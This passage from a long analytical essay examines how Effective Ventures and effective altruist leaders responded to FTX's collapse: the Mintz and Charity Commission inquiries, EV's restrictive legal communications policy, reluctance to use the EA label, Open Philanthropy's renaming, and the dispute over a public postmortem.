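Kagan sat on EV's board for part of 2023, so she was well placed to know what EV had asked for. But Robinson describes the investigation's purposes more broadly than she does. Ignoring a serious warning could count as one of the "other actions" that bear on whether someone should hold an influential position, so on his account Mintz had a reason to ask about warnings. The published finding covers only knowledge of the fraud, so outsiders learn equally little about the warnings whether Kagan or Robinson is right. The difference matters more for EV, because if the investigation was narrow, even its board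 never got a professional account of how its leaders had dealt with Bankman-Fried.

There is little sign that anyone lost a job because of the investigation. In a July 2024 post, AnonymousEAForumAccount was still asking whether anybody in a leadership position had been fired or reprimanded over FTX. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that he had asked repeatedly and knew of no staff EA organizations had let go over it. That would be worrying if Mintz found serious misjudgments, but appropriate otherwise. During the investigation, Mintz also objected to MacAskill publishing his own account, which for a time reduced what the public could learn.

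### The Charity Commission steps in

EV UK contacted the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It submitted a serious incident report, which the Commission expects from any charity that faces a significant loss of money or harm to its work or reputation. EV UK disclosed that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, and that two of its trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy. On 2 December, in answer to the Commission's questions, the trustees wrote that they had excluded colleagues with actual or perceived conflicts of interest from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

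The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December and announced it the following month. In *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, it wrote that it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees but saw potential risks to the charity's assets. The inquiry was to examine whether the trustees were protecting the charity's property and how well they were running it, including how they handled conflicts of interest and relationships with funders.

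The Charity Commission had powers that Mintz did not. Howie Lempel, then interim chief executive of EV UK, explained in *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2023) that the Commission could require the charity to hand over documents and individuals to answer questions. If it found serious problems, it could issue a warning, appoint an interim manager or replace trustees.

Commenters beneath Lempel's post tried to work out what EV should expect. One skimmed ten old inquiry reports and found that four of the charities had been dissolved or wound up, and four other cases had ended with measures such as disqualifying trustees or appointing new ones. The sample was a poor guide because, as another commenter noticed, many of these inquiries had begun with obvious wrongdoing, and only about half of all inquiries appeared to lead to a public report.

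EV fared much better than those charities. During the 17-month inquiry, the Commission used its legal power several times to obtain information from the trustees and third parties. It published its conclusions in *Charity Inquiry* on 22 May 2024. The inquiry also covered a matter unrelated to FTX, a safeguarding incident (one that raised questions about how the charity protects people from harm) that the trustees had reported in February 2023. The incident involved a trustee and happened before that person joined the board.

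| Subject | What the Commission approved | What it criticized |
|---|---|---|
| Money from FTX | The trustees quickly ringfenced it and obtained a legal defense against money-laundering charges from the National Crime Agency | Nothing |
| Conflicts of interest | The trustees excluded the two colleagues with FTX roles after the collapse. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX grants, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests | It was unclear whether those two were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. The charity gave no formal training on conflicts, and did not require new trustees to disclose them until October 2022 |
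| Finances | The charity strengthened its finance and legal teams | It did not follow its financial policies or review them regularly as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022 |
| Safeguarding | The trustees investigated the incident and revised their policies | The revised policies needed further work |

Ringfencing money means setting it apart so that nobody spends it. The trustees also had to consider British money-laundering law, under which a charity can commit an offense by handling money it suspects to be the proceeds of crime. A charity with such a suspicion can tell the National Crime Agency what it wants to do with the money and ask for a "defence against money laundering". If the agency grants one, the charity has a defense to the main money-laundering offenses for that transaction, but the agency does not certify that the money is clean. The trustees' request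 implies that they suspected the FTX money might be criminal property, and making it was the proper legal way to deal with that suspicion.

### Praise for the response, criticism of the preparation

Nearly all of the Commission's praise is for what the trustees did after FTX failed. Its main criticisms are of the years before, when EV prepared badly for such an emergency. Excluding the two trustees protected EV's decisions about the bankruptcy, but it came too late to affect the decisions to accept FTX's money and plan around it.

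The finding that no conflict went unmanaged is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a trustee also runs a foundation that offers the charity a grant. If the charity has a rule on conflicts of interest, the trustee declares the conflict and leaves the room, and the minutes record it. Without a rule, the minutes may not mention the conflict, whether or not the trustee influenced the decision. The Commission could demand documents, but only those that existed. It looked for signs that a trustee had acted against the charity's interests and found none. But accepting a large grant would have seemed beneficial to almost any board in early 2022, so a biased trustee and an impartial one might well have voted the same way.

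The Commission gave no examples of the financial failings, but Robinson has since described one. In 2022, some of EV's projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet sent. They were in effect spending EV's general funds, which nobody had assigned to them, and EV had no clear process for what would happen if a project ran out of money. Robinson called this a clear mistake. The fraud made it costly, but it would have been a mistake even with an honest donor, who could also have gone bankrupt or changed their mind.

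In *Statement On Charity Commission Inquiry Into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, Lempel wrote in January 2023 that the charity was "not reliant on the FTX-related funds for its future operations". Robinson later wrote that EV had been in a financial crisis, had counted on receiving millions from FTX over the coming years, and faced claims over the money it already had. Both statements may be accurate, since Lempel was writing only about the UK charity and Robinson about both EV charities together. But a project leader or donor who read only Lempel's statement would have underestimated the risk.

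Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the Commission's report, emphasized that the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing", and listed the trustees' good decisions. Rob Gledhill, who had succeeded Lempel, was more open in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2024). He mentioned the lack of clarity about conflicts, but not that the charity had failed to follow its own financial policies. A commenter named Ramiro pointed out the omission and found it frustrating that a movement built partly on criticizing ineffective charities had lacked basic controls at one of its central organizations. Gledhill agreed that the full report gave "a more rounded picture than my quick summary".

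Other readers were more impressed. Ben West, the former Alameda employee, had expected a bland statement that the Commission had found nothing to act on, and he took the Commission's compliments as a sign that EV's staff had done more than they had to. Another commenter, Joshua Blake, gave the fairest short summary of the report when he wrote that EV had fallen below the expected standard in several areas and had fixed the problems to the Commission's satisfaction.

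The inquiry seems to have changed little at EV. The rule on disclosing conflicts dates from October 2022, the month before FTX failed, so neither the collapse nor the inquiry can have caused it. EV says it began expanding its finance and legal teams before the inquiry opened, and Robinson has written that none of its reforms came from the Commission's recommendations. Gledhill also denied that the Commission had encouraged EV to break up. The Commission gave formal guidance on 3 January 2024, but the only guidance described in its findings concerned safeguarding. The prospect of an inquiry may have had more effect than the inquiry. EV had wanted to show the regulator initiative from the start, and Robinson acknowledges that outside scrutiny helped push EV to examine how it worked.

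### What neither inquiry answered

The Commission could compel evidence and published its findings, but it regulated only EV UK, which repaid about $4.2 million, or roughly 16%, of the $26.8 million that the two EV charities returned to the estate. The Commission had no authority over the American charity, on whose board Bankman-Fried had served until 2019. Mintz could examine both charities and all their projects, but only one conclusion from its work became public.

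Neither Mintz nor the Charity Commission published anything about what leaders did with the complaints from people who left Alameda in 2018, or about the July 2022 message that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried. They also published nothing about why 80,000 Hours and others had held him up as an example, or what checks EV had made before taking his money. Two months after the Commission finished, AnonymousEAForumAccount still listed the complaints, the July 2022 message and EV's checks as open questions.

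The Commission might have addressed the last of these questions. Its general guidance is that charities should know their donors, and its inquiry covered relationships between trustees and funders. But its report considered the risk to the charity's assets only from the collapse onwards, and did not mention checks on FTX beforehand. The other questions were further from its job, which is to check that trustees obey the law and look after their charity's money. It would not normally judge whether a careers website had praised the wrong person, or investigate why a group of leaders from different organizations had paid little attention to a message. In a press release, the Charity Commission (2024) explained that it had wanted to make sure EV had protected itself against "financial or reputational damage". That is a sensible aim for a regulator, but the movement's members also wanted to know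 whether its leaders had shown poor judgment.

The finding that nobody at EV knew of the fraud does not settle whether anyone there was reckless or negligent. The law distinguishes knowingly helping to cause harm from recklessness, which is seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, and from negligence, which is missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed. If a hospital hires a surgeon after three former colleagues have warned that he lies about his results, and he later injures patients, an investigator may truthfully report that nobody at the hospital knew he would. The patients would still want to know who received the warnings and why the hospital hired him.

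Mintz's finding is also no evidence for either side in the dispute over what MacAskill heard in 2018. Whether people told him that Bankman-Fried was merely reckless or also dishonest, they could not have told him about a fraud that had not yet begun, so Mintz was equally likely to publish the same finding in either case.

Kagan's criticism is therefore compatible with everything the two inquiries published. She believes that some leaders ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and tied the movement to FTX. They could have done all this without knowing about a crime. West doubts that a wider inquiry would teach anyone much about catching fraud, because rumors are a poor way to detect it. He may be right, but Kagan's criticism is mainly about how leaders treated the information they had. EV may already have some of the evidence on this in Mintz's interview notes, since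 Halperin's team spoke to dozens of people who knew about EV's relationship with FTX.

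## Why organizations said little: legal advice and reputation

Many of the people who could have answered the questions that Mintz and the Charity Commission left open were on EV's staff or boards. From November 2022, they needed EV's permission to speak publicly about FTX, a rule EV adopted on its lawyers' advice. The rule probably explains most of the silence in the first few months, but it explains less of the later silence. It never applied to Open Philanthropy or to AI companies, whose leaders may have had other reasons for keeping their distance from FTX or effective altruism.

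### EV's communications policy

At first, EV required central approval for every public statement about FTX, including forum posts and podcast appearances. Shakeel Hashim, then CEA's head of communications, told forum readers in November 2022 that they would hear much less than they wanted. He expected long legal proceedings in which opposing lawyers would scrutinize every word. The facts were also unclear, and the staff who might have explained them were busy with the emergency.

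EV loosened the policy a little in late December and much more in February 2023. After the February change, staff and board members needed approval only for comments on EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX, and EV gave them some approved wording. But most people were asking about the relationship with FTX. By October 2024, EV required approval only for comments on its legal structure and on the details and legal implications of its settlement with the bankruptcy estate.

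Organizations said little at first partly because they did not yet know the facts. EV, for example, needed time to work out how much FTX money it held. Staff had to find out which of its two charities had received each payment, whether money from Alameda counted, how much the projects had already spent, and what had happened to grants that the Future Fund had promised but not yet paid.

The policy soon caused problems. On 30 November, CNBC reported that the charity had sent the Charity Commission a serious incident report about FTX. EV UK had sent it 11 days earlier. A forum user wrote in *CEA serious incident report* that they had seen no comment on it from CEA, which was still asking for donations on its website. The report was a sign that the trustees were doing their duty, but supporters heard about it from a news channel and had to guess what it meant.

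### How an opponent uses a public statement

A week or two into the crisis, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with no role in it, tried to explain organizations' silence to frustrated forum readers. In *The relative silence on FTX/SBF is likely the result of sound legal advice* (2022), he wrote that lawyers almost always tell clients not to discuss a dispute that may end up in court, even with friends and family. Whitmer had recently left the partnership of a large international firm, where he had worked on lawsuits over the failures of Enron and Lehman Brothers. He had also just lost a Future Fund grant, so he had his own reasons for wanting answers.

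The main reason is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other side and from outsiders. A court can compel anyone who refuses. Discovery covers private emails and chat messages, so lawyers for a bankruptcy estate can compare a public statement with what the speaker wrote earlier. Any contradiction helps them, including an innocent one. Whitmer had found that even his smartest clients struggled to separate what they had known at the time from what they had later read in the press. A trustee who wrote in December 2022 that "we knew Alameda kept poor records" might have learned it from a newspaper the week before, but an opponent would quote the sentence as proof that the charity had taken money from a firm it knew to be badly run.

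Statements by senior people are especially risky. Jason, a lawyer who replied to Whitmer, explained that an organization has no mind of its own, so courts look at what its people knew. A chief executive who writes that she knew something while in office has probably established that her organization knew it too, though the same statement from a junior employee may not be enough. A frank statement can also lead to a lawsuit that wouldn't otherwise have been filed, because American lawyers must investigate a claim before taking it to court, and the statement leaves them less to investigate.

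Speaking publicly can also harm other people. An honest account of the Alameda split would have to describe what others did, and a determined reader could work out who they were. Whitmer added that the estate pays its lawyers from money that would otherwise go to creditors, so a misleading remark that makes those lawyers waste time on a false lead costs FTX's customers money.

### Why EV could not explain its reasons

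EV found it hard even to explain its silence, because doing so could jeopardize legal privilege. If a manager quotes a lawyer's reasoning on a forum, or forwards a legal memo to a friend at another charity, an opponent may argue that the advice is no longer privileged. EV could therefore tell its staff not to post about FTX, but it was wary of telling them what risks the lawyers saw.

EV's structure added to the difficulty. EV UK and EV US were separate charities that worked together every day, so they had to find out whether legal advice stayed privileged under British and American law when one passed it to the other. American law protects more communications. For example, American courts generally protect what employees tell their company's lawyers during an internal investigation, while English courts have sometimes refused to do so unless a lawsuit was already in prospect. But Americans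 also sue more readily, so a document shared between the two charities might have only the weaker British protection while facing the greater American risk of a lawsuit. Until EV understood the rules, the safe course was to assume that it did.

EV took a long time and spent a lot of money to understand the legal issues, and some people there now believe that the first advice they received about privilege was wrong. When FTX failed, EV had one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022 and covered the projects operating in Britain. EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. Nobody on staff was well placed to ask outside lawyers which risks were serious and which were remote.

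### A dozen projects and one policy

If a CEA employee had written a candid post about how CEA treated Bankman-Fried, CEA might have gained from it, because its work depends on the trust of the movement's members. But anyone suing over the post would have sued EV, whose money also paid for BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses and other projects that had no wish to discuss FTX. Those projects would have shared the legal risk and gained nothing. EV's leaders chose to be cautious on behalf of all of them. Robinson says he is glad that EV is breaking up, partly because it separates such risks.

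One policy covered all of EV's projects, but few outsiders understood EV's structure before the collapse. When a careers service, an AI research group and a conference organizer all went quiet at about the same time, it looked as though many independent leaders had separately decided to say nothing. Because the projects shared a policy, the silence of a dozen was little more informative than the silence of one. Robinson thinks EV should have explained its structure publicly long before November 2022.

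### MacAskill's unpublished drafts

When the Future Fund's team resigned, it promised to try to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*). MacAskill signed that message and published his own statement about FTX, then said very little about it in public for 17 months. He explained the delay in *Personal reflections on FTX*.

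Soon after the collapse, MacAskill drafted a blog post and replies to forum comments. His own lawyers strongly opposed publishing them. They had no particular worry about him, but they had seen many people talk about ongoing cases and regret it. EV was also very cautious, and the people who read his drafts disagreed about whether publishing them would help. His advisers said matters would be clearer by January, then kept pushing the date back.

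By March 2023 MacAskill felt ready to speak and had drafted another post. This time Mintz objected. The firm feared that his account would influence what other witnesses told its investigators, and MacAskill recalls being told that the draft came close to making Mintz consider resigning from the investigation. EV wanted to follow Mintz's view but could not share its legal advice with him, so he found it hard to weigh the pros and cons for himself. That same month, TIME published its report on the early warnings, which contained the most detailed accusations against him, while his own draft remained unpublished.

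Mintz's concern was legitimate, because investigators want each witness's own memory, and someone who had read MacAskill's version of 2018 might have unconsciously adjusted theirs to fit. But after readers had waited months so that Mintz could collect untainted evidence, EV published only one conclusion from the investigation and none of the evidence.

Mintz finished its investigation in September 2023, and EV had settled with the FTX estate by December. Travel and scheduling then added four months to the roughly 13 months of delay caused by lawyers and investigators. MacAskill traveled in December and January and planned to record podcasts in February, but the schedule of one host, Sam Harris, delayed him another month. The interviews came out in April 2024. MacAskill wrote that he still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decisions would have been, but wished he had assumed from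 the start that everything would take years.

EV was slow even to explain the policy. Rebecca Kagan and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who sat on the boards of EV US and EV UK, each intended to write more about it, but both resigned soon afterwards. Robinson meant to finish their drafts but prioritized other work. In a forum comment, he described a queue of public statements he expected to write after starting as head of CEA. About six weeks into that job, he told readers that he knew about their concerns over FTX and had just begun a planned six-week break. He published his long account of EV's reforms, including its communications policy, that October.

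### What speaking would have cost

Lawyers told EV that speaking was risky, but they seldom quantified the risk. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong tried to estimate it in a reply to Whitmer. He guessed that fewer than one in ten EA leaders who wrote publicly about FTX would become seriously involved in legal proceedings, and that each of those would spend about $10,000 on lawyers and 25 hours of their own time. That averages to less than $1,000 and two and a half hours for each leader who spoke. Habryka thought most leaders would gladly give up that much money and time to talk freely.

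Habryka also paid a researcher to see who had been drawn into earlier cases. In the main trial over Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the witnesses she found had volunteered, investigated the case, or worked for Enron or its auditors. None of them resembled the head of a charity that had taken a fraudster's donations. Jason answered that criminal trials involve few outsiders and that most of the burden comes from civil lawsuits. The trustee recovering money for the victims of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud had filed about 1,000 such lawsuits, and his firm's fees had reached $1.4 billion. Asked for an example of someone in the position of EA's leaders, Jason estimated how many people such lawsuits affect. He expected the FTX estate to be interested in anyone who had worked on the Future Fund and in the top officials of any organization that had received more than $5 million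 from the fund.

Jason's estimates for organizations were far higher than Habryka's for individuals. He put the cost of answering demands for documents at $10,000 to $100,000 for an outside organization and perhaps ten times as much for EV. Making a substantive statement might add 10 to 25% to the legal costs of an organization already facing a lawsuit. The organization would also need to investigate itself to be sure the statement was true. Jason had little confidence in these numbers and wrote that he would never give a client such an estimate.

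The largest possible cost of speaking was a weaker position against the estate. EV eventually returned $26.8 million. If a careless statement had raised the chance of losing that sum by five percentage points, the expected cost would have been about $1.3 million. Habryka and Jason could both be roughly right, since an employee might risk only $1,000 of her own money by writing a post that cost her employer $1 million. EV's silence did not reduce what it repaid, which equaled everything it had received from FTX in 2022, but it may have prevented other claims. Some individuals were also at legal risk. Alameda's bankruptcy estate was in litigation with Nick Beckstead until the case was dismissed.

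Habryka objected more broadly that true information should help courts and creditors. He thought FTX's customers would want people who had known Bankman-Fried to tell everything. Whitmer replied that statements made outside court, without an oath or careful questioning, usually add confusion. Both were willing to bet on their views, but Whitmer doubted that anyone could design a bet to settle the question.

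A commenter on Whitmer's post used a formula to argue that candor can mislead a court. A judge's odds of guilt are the true odds multiplied by the bias of the prosecution and the bias of the defense, so the judge gets the right answer only if the two biases cancel. Suppose the true chance of guilt is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the prosecution makes the evidence look three times as strong as it is and the defense does not push back, the judge's odds rise to 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. The model is a reasonable argument for having a lawyer in court but a weaker one for saying nothing to the public, because people who want to know why a charity trusted its donor are not prosecuting anyone and have no opposing lawyer to correct for what the charity leaves out.

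### Robinson's verdict on the policy

Robinson has since called the policy too conservative, and says EV's leaders were fairly confident of this at the time. When they pressed outside lawyers to explain a restriction, they often found that the advice had been too broad and that more topics were safe to discuss. But the few people able to revise the policy were overworked and usually had something more urgent to do. One of them told Robinson that they had spent too much time getting individual statements approved, when they should have learned the law well enough to rewrite the whole policy. This is what Argyris and Schön call single-loop learning, because EV kept correcting particular refusals without changing the assumption behind them.

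When EV loosened some of its rules, it explained the changes to its own staff so poorly that they remained frightened or confused and kept quiet. Robinson thinks the policy seriously damaged the movement's ability to understand what had happened, harmed many people connected with EV, and led members to lose trust in prominent leaders and institutions. Yet he remains "very unsure" whether adopting a strict policy was a mistake, since it may have spared people undeserved lawsuits. The leaders had little legal experience and no time to gain it, and he thinks following expert advice is usually sensible in that position.

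His uncertainty is reasonable for the first weeks. Nobody can know how many lawsuits the silence prevented, and a charity that ignored its lawyers' repeated warnings and then lost its money would have had no good excuse. The policy is harder to defend after February 2023. By then, EV's leaders believed it was too strict, knew it had serious drawbacks, and had learned that the lawyers would usually give way when questioned. Hiring another capable person to question them would have cost far less than the Mintz investigation.

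The case for silence was also stronger for individuals than for EV. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* had little doubt that anyone who had worked for the Future Fund or formally advised it was right to protect themselves by following advice to say nothing. But a charity exists to serve a purpose beyond its own safety, and its lawyers are poorly placed to judge how its silence affects other people. Another reader suggested that if building the movement had been worth some number of millions, risking a fifth of that on lawsuits might have been worthwhile to spare its members the frustration of this silence. EV could not simply have taken that risk, because some of the losses would have fallen on projects and people who had not agreed to it. It could have promised to cover their legal costs, as the first commenter pointed out, though only while its own money lasted.

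### Whether silence suggests guilt

Whitmer urged readers to infer from the silence only that people were getting and following good legal advice. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* disagreed because some statements make a lawsuit less likely. An organization that has done nothing wrong has good reason to say so, and a reader who expects an innocent party to deny an accusation 75% of the time can learn something from the lack of a denial.

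How much a reader learns from silence depends on how freely innocent people can speak. A reader might think there is a 20% chance that an accusation is true, and assume that a guilty party would never deny it. If innocent people deny false accusations 75% of the time, silence raises the chance to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%. If a strict policy cuts that rate to 5%, silence raises the chance only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 21%. Whitmer was therefore nearly right about November 2022, when EV's rules silenced everyone alike, but his advice became less reliable as those rules loosened.

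The most informative silences are about things people left out once they were free to talk. For example, MacAskill is not known to have denied hearing ethical complaints about Bankman-Fried, and that omission is better evidence than the months in which he said nothing. It is not strong evidence, because he also wrote that the subject still felt like "walking through a minefield". His words could bring unfair lawsuits on other people, and some of those involved did not want to discuss it.

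### Condemning the fraud without explaining the connection

Leaders of the movement did speak publicly about the fraud itself. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), posted within days, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy called it "outrageous, unacceptable" and said he was furious. He added that he did not know whether or when he would write down more detailed thoughts. 80,000 Hours published a statement on the collapse and a separate post about its earlier content on Bankman-Fried, and its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, wrote that he was appalled. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization outside EV, each published reflections.

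Jason noted in the discussion under Whitmer's post that condemning fraud carries little legal risk and that readers learn almost nothing from it, because nobody would admit to approving of fraud. People wanted to know how each organization had dealt with Bankman-Fried, but organizations said least about this, even about basic facts such as his early donations and his jobs in the movement.

Karnofsky's caution is harder to attribute to legal risk than MacAskill's. As far as Habryka's researcher knew, Open Philanthropy had received no money from FTX. Another participant answered that Karnofsky had close personal ties to Anthropic, which the estate might target because FTX had invested in it. Karnofsky had said he preferred to wait until his views settled, and the researcher thought this entirely reasonable.

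Some people defended silence as a way to protect the movement's reputation. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* who had spent 20 years at a multinational company thought that any admission that the movement "should have done better" would lead the public to equate it with Bankman-Fried. The commenter thought leaders should have said only that he had defrauded effective altruism just as he had defrauded his investors.

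Another commenter answered that companies responding to a scandal in the usual way also remove everyone close to it, whether or not they did anything wrong. EA organizations had declined to treat MacAskill and Beckstead that way because it would have been unfair and careless of the truth, so they could not consistently refuse an open investigation on the ground that companies do not hold them. The same commenter pointed out that most charities in trouble have to satisfy a varied group of donors, whereas EV had only one donor that mattered, Open Philanthropy, which was close to the movement's leaders. This weakens the comparison with a multinational, because a company that stays silent for too long will face pressure from its customers and shareholders. Members of the movement had worked for years at reduced salaries, but they could not put pressure on EV by withholding a grant.

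### Anthropic and the effective altruist label

In March 2025, Wired asked two people at Anthropic about the company's links to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, its president, said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She said she did not identify with the label and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists there but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025) criticized both answers. Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January, and Askell used to be married to MacAskill.

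The quotations may give a harsher impression than Amodei and Askell intended. They total 44 words in a long article, which also reported that many of Anthropic's early investors had links to the movement. Amodei has elsewhere compared the relationship to agreeing with some of a political ideology's views without belonging to the party. Askell's website displays her membership of Giving What We Can, which suggests she is not trying to hide a connection.

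In *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, the forum user Mjreard connects such answers with FTX. He argues that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 began to call themselves "EA adjacent" afterwards, while keeping the same beliefs and often the same jobs. He thinks the shock of losing money and standing led people in the movement to imagine that outsiders blamed them, when most outsiders had barely heard of effective altruism. He does not accuse Amodei or Askell of lying, but he thinks evasive answers did more harm than the association would have, since anyone who knew enough to ask could look up the connection.

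Readers of Mjreard's essay offered other explanations. One had stopped using the label before FTX collapsed because she felt that leaders had ignored her concerns about racism, and she suspected that others felt similarly betrayed over the warnings about Bankman-Fried. A British reader recalled that many people working on EA causes had avoided the label even before 2020 because they saw effective altruism as a question, not an identity. Others wanted to seem impartial, or did not want strangers to assume they held every view common in the movement.

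For Anthropic, one reader thought disagreement about AI mattered more than FTX. Many effective altruists who work on AI safety still debate whether anyone should try to build AI as capable as people, which Anthropic is trying to do. Another reader pointed out that people from the movement were much closer to real power than in 2018, and that politics rewards those who keep their opinions to themselves. Both explanations are at least as plausible as Mjreard's, and neither Amodei nor Askell gave FTX as a reason. The readers' stories suggest FTX strengthened a habit some people already had. They cannot show by how much, particularly as one reader admitted they could not tell a strategic reason for avoiding the label from simple worry about status.

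A commenter from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, identified less with effective altruism than before, partly because PauseAI welcomes people who do not share effective altruist principles. But the commenter always explained the connection when asked, and was angry at friends who had abandoned effective altruism after FTX collapsed.

### Why Open Philanthropy changed its name

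Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, almost exactly three years after FTX's bankruptcy. It did not mention FTX among its reasons, though a reader might suspect that the movement's largest funder was trying to escape its reputation.

The organization changed its name mainly because the sources of the money it gave away had changed. For most of its history it had worked almost entirely for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and many people assumed it was just their foundation. In 2024 it directed more than $100 million from other donors, and by November 2025 it had directed more than twice that amount for the year, according to Vox's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). It turned its programs into funds that other donors could join, and wanted a name that suggested collaboration. When asked, its chief executive,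 Alexander Berger, said the new arrangement wasn't meant to solve a problem and that the organization was returning to its original aim of helping many donors.

The old name also caused confusion. According to Aaron Gertler's forum post *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), journalists had come to meetings believing that Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and some grant applicants had mistaken it for the Open Society Foundations. Gertler wrote that the organization's relationship with effective altruism would not change and that it would keep funding CEA and other groups that support the movement.

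Little suggests that Open Philanthropy changed its name to distance itself from effective altruism, though an organization can have motives it does not announce. The old name did not contain the words "effective altruism", so dropping it was a poor way to shed the association, and telling the movement's own forum that nothing had changed would have defeated the purpose. The change did remove the word "open". In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organization said that in its early years it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and had even written candidly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. It said that this "radical transparency" had not scaled well as it grew, and that openness was now one value among several.

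## The dispute over a public postmortem

Many people kept quiet during the lawsuits and investigations because of legal advice. That leaves open whether EV, CEA or Open Philanthropy should have paid someone to write a public account afterwards. Members of the movement began asking for one in November 2022. In October 2024 Zachary Robinson, by then head of both CEA and EV US, explained why he thought paying for one was a poor use of money.

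### How the demand grew

About a week after FTX failed, a forum member suggested that CEA, Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, a research organization, hire someone with no ties to the movement to investigate whether any of their leading figures had known about the fraud. The member suspected nobody in particular but pointed out that small risks add up. If each of the 100 most influential people had a 0.1% chance of having known, independently of the others, the chance that none of them knew was 0.999^100, or about 90%. Another member thought it unlikely that leaders had known, and wanted an investigator to ask how the movement had let this happen.

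Mintz later answered the narrower question for EV. Rebecca Kagan was well placed to judge how EV's leaders treated the broader one. In January 2023 she was one of three members of EV US's board, and another, Nick Beckstead, could not take part in decisions about FTX. EV announced that April that Kagan had resigned. She had planned to explain why, but decided that doing so would do her serious harm and change nothing.

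A year later, in April 2024, Kagan changed her mind and said she had left because of "significant disagreements with the board of EV and EA leadership". She supported EV's decisions to repay the estate and break itself up, but feared that the movement would not learn from its relationship with FTX. She asked for an outside investigation with public results, and for clarity about who, if anyone, leads effective altruism and what they are responsible for. She thought CEA was a logical home for both projects.

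Kagan named none of the leaders she criticized. Replying to her post, David Mathers worried that this vagueness could help people escape responsibility for bad behavior, or make forgivable mistakes sound much worse than they were. The vagueness also cast suspicion on anyone who had raised concerns internally and been ignored. Robinson said he had contacted her, and Patrick Gruban, a new EV trustee, publicly asked to hear more so that the board could avoid repeating mistakes.

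Days earlier, Rob Bensinger's *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024) had asked whether anyone was being paid to examine how the movement had handled Bankman-Fried. Bensinger wanted to know what had happened, and thought it might have helped if the story of the Alameda split had spread more widely. He did not expect an inquiry to find that members should have spotted the fraud, and he was wary of people "performatively self-flagellating". CEA staff, Kagan and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong confirmed that nobody was conducting such an inquiry. Bensinger was also reacting to Robinson's recent article in the Washington Post, which he thought wrongly implied that EV or CEA had already carried out an investigation aimed at improving the movement's institutions.

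The longest argument for an inquiry came that July from AnonymousEAForumAccount, who compared leaders' statements with press reports and listed the questions that the public record left open. Some were about decisions that nobody had publicly discussed. The questions included whether any EA leader had vouched for Bankman-Fried to Alameda's early funders, what checks Beckstead or others had made on FTX before the Future Fund opened, and whether other members of EV's board had shared Kagan's concerns. AnonymousEAForumAccount argued that no single person knew the whole story, so the movement could not tell reasonable decisions from mistakes. An inquiry might therefore clear some leaders and criticize others.

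AnonymousEAForumAccount also complained that leaders who opposed an inquiry had never made their case in public. Three months later, Robinson did.

### Robinson's case against another inquiry

Robinson distinguished between two purposes that an inquiry might serve. It could rebuild trust by establishing who had known what and showing that nobody was hiding serious wrongdoing. Or it could improve the way organizations work, for example through a blameless postmortem. He expected an inquiry to fail at both, for five reasons:

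1. Courts, journalists and authors have published so much that only private information would add anything useful.
2. The people who hold this information risk lawsuits, damaged reputations and public criticism, so they would talk only if the investigator promised to leave out names and details.
3. A report without names and details would not restore trust, because readers could not tell whether the investigator had been thorough and fair.
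4. Skeptics would not believe an investigator from an established EA organization, and one from outside would find the movement hard to understand and its members hard to convince.
5. An inquiry would cost a lot of money and staff time, and there were better ways to spend both.

He added that anyone with information could already share it, because EV's communications policy no longer prevented this. He also worried that publicizing every error of judgment would make leaders too cautious, though he would support naming anyone who had known about the fraud or helped with it. He accepted that he might be underestimating the chance of success.

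### What the public record leaves out

Robinson had met supporters of an inquiry who did not know how much was already public. But most of the open questions concern the charities, and the published material is mainly about FTX. Prosecutors at Bankman-Fried's trial had to establish what happened to customers' deposits, and had no reason to ask whether EV had followed the donor-vetting rules it announced in 2021.

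After almost two years running EV US, Robinson wrote that EV had a policy on checking donors before November 2022, but that it was unclear to him how much effort anyone had put into researching them. EV's files could probably settle much of this, since reports and invoices from the firm it had hired to research donors should show whether the firm ever looked into Bankman-Fried.

In April 2024, an anonymous forum user tested how much could be learned from the public record. In a comment under Kagan's post, they described going through the history in order, starting with Bankman-Fried's decision to earn to give, and asking at each stage what people in the movement had done, how it might have contributed to the crime and what to change. They concluded that the founding of the FTX Foundation and the Future Fund raised the biggest questions. That stage is worth examining, but public sources do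 not show what checks anyone made on FTX at the time, so Robinson is right that a useful inquiry would need private information.

### Would the people who know talk?

Gregory Lewis, another forum member, imagined a potential witness asking, "What's in it for me?" Anyone with useful information, he wrote, probably had some connection to the scandal and could expect talking to be unpleasant and perhaps disastrous for their reputation.

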